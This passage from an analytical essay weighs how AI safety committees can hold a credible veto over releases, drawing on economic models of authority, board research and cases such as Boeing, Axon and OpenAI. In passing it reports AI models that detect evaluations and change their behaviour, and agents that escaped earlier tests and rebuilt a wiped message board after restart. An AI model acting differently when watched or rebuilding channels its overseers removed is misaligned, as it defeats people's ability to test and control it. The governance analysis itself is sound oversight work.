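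The independent committee prevents 4.2 unsafe releases and blocks about 8.6 more safe models, or about two for each unsafe release prevented. It is worth having if an unsafe release does more than about twice as much harm as losing a safe model. The committee that mostly repeats management's view blocks safe models at the same ratio but does only a fifth as much good, although the company could describe both committees to the public in the same words.

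### Whoever has the information tends to decide

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority helps explain why a committee might agree with management so often. In the model, a superior has the right to decide. The probability that she learns enough to judge the options is E, and the probability that her subordinate does is e. She picks the project she prefers if she is informed, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes.

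The subordinate makes the decision in (1 − E) × e of cases, where E is the share of cases the superior understands and e is the share the subordinate understands. If a committee understands one AI model in five and management understands nine in ten, the committee in practice decides 20 percent of cases and management 72 percent, even if the charter gives every decision to the committee. In the other 8 percent, neither knows enough, and in the theory nothing goes ahead.

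A superior investigates less when she has many subordinates or when the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for a company's annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. A safety committee that first hears about a model at the final review is in a similar position, especially if a competitor is about to release something comparable. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate might submit a project late if the superior would dislike it, so that she has less time to investigate it. A committee could reasonably treat a last-minute submission as a reason to examine the model more closely.

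The conclusion about rubber-stamping assumes that the uninformed superior expects to gain something from any project the subordinate would propose, which fits ordinary business better than safety. If one of the possible projects would do real harm, she can refuse all of them until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not the harmful one. Kolter's committee seems to have done something like this when it held up models by asking for more data. An uninformed committee can therefore still influence decisions if it is willing to wait and can verify the evidence it gets.

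Giving a committee more power can also lead people to tell it less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may keep quiet because he fears the superior will use the information to overrule him. Adams and Ferreira (2007) find a similar problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A well-informed board gives the chief executive better advice but also scrutinizes him more closely. Because an independent board is tougher, the chief executive may tell it less, so a friendlier board can be better.

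*Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) offers another model of how a board's attitude affects what it learns. It cites OpenAI's brief removal of Sam Altman as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship between a board and a CEO. It suggests that boards dominated by academics or former regulators tend to be aggressive, because these directors may care mostly about their reputations.

These models are about running a company well, so they do not show that a friendly safety committee makes releases safer. But they suggest that an outsider who puts tough directors on a committee should also give them sources of information that do not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. These could be the committee's own staff, outside assessors who report to it directly, or the anonymous warnings that California requires companies to pass on.

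### Testing six conditions against the cases

The models and cases suggest six conditions for a veto to change decisions: its holder has information, its holder is protected from removal, the veto is not easy to override, its scope begins early enough, the standard is agreed, and an outside authority reacts when someone bypasses the veto.

The best-supported explanation for why some vetoes change decisions is that the people who hold them have the relevant information. OpenAI's committee could not have objected to the July tests unless someone had told it about the earlier escapes. Information is not enough by itself, though. Boeing's engineers knew about the alarming MCAS test, but no rule required them to report it.

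Even complete access to an AI model may leave a veto holder badly informed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior, and that access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A committee should therefore see records of what models did in ordinary use as well as their test results.

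Protection from removal seems to matter less than one might expect. Facebook's compliance officers have some of the best job protection in the table but no express right to reject a product. An American drug company's head of quality has no such protection, but a failed laboratory test is a very good reason to refuse. Someone who refuses on judgment alone lacks that support, so job protection probably matters more for an AI safety officer than for a Qualified Person.

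A company can also abolish the whole body. Google closed an outside advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general make it harder for the company to abolish its safety committee.

A veto that is easy to override has a more serious weakness. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that nobody can formally delegate a decision within an organization, because the boss can always reverse it. If so, a veto that rests only on company policy is a promise by the chief executive, which gives outsiders a strong reason to insist on a statute or an enforceable agreement. The rule for ethics boards is a good model, since it lets hospital officials cancel a study the board has approved but not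 approve one it has refused.

A veto may also fail because someone can go ahead without formally overriding it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to stop an AI system from the technical means of stopping it. If Rosie Campbell's testimony about GPT-4 in India is right, Microsoft could ignore the joint board because it already had the model. European drug companies, by contrast, keep each batch in quarantine until the Qualified Person certifies it. An AI developer could copy this by setting up the servers that customers use so that no model can be moved onto them without a digital key held by the committee.

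The scope of a veto mattered at OpenAI in July 2026, because the danger came from a test rather than a launch. Citing a United Nations scientific panel, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI wiped its agents' message board and restarted its evaluations, the agents built a new board within days. Only a veto that covered the restart could have prevented that. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want an outside supervisor to be able to stop a company from starting a very large training run, letting agents work outside a sandbox, or releasing a very capable model.

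They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They acknowledge that a long review can still be a bad one. But if checking took longer and longer while models came out faster, outsiders could see that the reviewers were falling behind.

An agreed standard helps but isn't essential. Two ethics boards refused the fictitious study without any numerical limit to cite, though the third approved it, which shows how inconsistent such judgments can be. A standard can also restrict a veto, as it did at Boeing, so it works better as a minimum, with the veto holder free to refuse a product that meets it.

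The outside authority matters most after someone has ignored the veto holder. Schuett and colleagues describe the case of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and had set up an ethics board for its AI products. The company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the problem but left the board unable to do its work.

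A regulator with strong powers may also hesitate to use them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Switzerland's financial regulator had been worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI does not have to report a bypass to California and Delaware, so they might never get to decide whether to act.

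### A test for a credible stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to say publicly who can stop a release. Under their criteria for judging the answers, a company should name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should also describe a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

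OpenAI would perhaps get halfway to passing the test. Kolter is a named chair, but the test requires an individual, not a committee, to answer for each decision. The agreements with the attorneys general have a clear date. Kolter's two delays provide a number and evidence that the power to stop a release has been used, but OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to check them. A Qualified Person's certificate better meets the requirements for a name and a date.

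The test helps expose vague claims, and a company could answer it without waiting for a new law. It is less useful for recognizing a strong veto, because a company could pass while its chief executive remained free to overrule the named person or dismiss them the next day. Rosenbacke and colleagues address this separately by asking each company to publish who holds each power, who can override it, and which body must be told about an override. They disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted their proposals.

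The paper supports its case with a list of fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee, quarantine for ships and the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line. It claims that almost all of these began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The list does not support this claim because it has no column for how each mechanism began. It labels each mechanism by the question it illustrates, and fourteen are labeled as examples of someone inside an organization being able to say no. The paper doesn't explain how its authors chose the labels.

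Several entries count against the claim. The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree before either could inspect the other's missile sites, and an international committee of bank supervisors wrote the capital rules that the list cites. The fifty are also a poor sample because they were ranked by how familiar they are to general readers, and few readers will have heard of a rule that failed early and disappeared. The paper calls the examples illustrations, not evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. They are best read that way because they cannot show which of the six conditions matters most.

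### Objections to a veto

One objection to vetoes is that a competitor may release a similar model anyway, so the company with the veto loses customers and the public is no safer. This objection is strong when several companies' models will soon have the dangerous ability, but much weaker when the danger comes from one company's mistake. For example, Hugging Face would have been better off if OpenAI had stopped its tests, whatever other developers were doing.

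Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company can slow only itself. They suggest that binding stops should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up, as some treaties do, though companies that agree to delay together may face problems under competition law. They also argue that hospitals and banks will prefer to buy from a developer that can show who checked a model, but concede that this will happen only if customers ask who checked it.

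A veto can also blur responsibility. Management can blame the committee for approving a bad model, and Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board. In the invented example, the committee that mostly repeats management's view stops making a difference if management passes 70 percent of unsafe models instead of 60, because the company then releases 6 unsafe models, as it did with no committee. Lax management matters much less with an independent committee, which would let only 3 through even if management passed every unsafe model.

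The best protection is to keep management responsible for a release after the committee has approved it, as European law does with drug companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also record who challenged each decision and who overrode the challenge. But too much personal responsibility can lead to excessive caution. They mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to operate on very sick patients, and a safety officer could similarly protect herself by blocking any unusual release.

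Such an officer would block too many safe models, and this matters more when unsafe models are rare. If only 1 of the 100 models were unsafe, the independent committee would block about 22 additional safe models for every unsafe release it prevented, instead of two. With the original numbers, if the committee reviewed every refused model afresh, it would block about 5 safe models instead of 13, but unsafe releases would rise from 1.8 to about 3. The results should be better if the developer fixed the faults before the second review.

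A captured committee approves too much, and outsiders will find this harder to detect than a committee that blocks too much. A company complains loudly when a committee blocks too much, but nobody inside has much reason to complain about one that approves everything. If a committee has never refused anything, its defenders can say that management has learned not to propose dangerous releases, and they may be right. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often a superior overrules subordinates is misleading unless one allows for the projects that subordinates never proposed because they expected a refusal.

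A committee can support that defense with records of which models staff withdrew or changed before the final review, and why. It can also hold a drill. For example, OpenAI's committee could order a halt to a training run without warning, with an outside assessor present, and time how long the last agent takes to stop.
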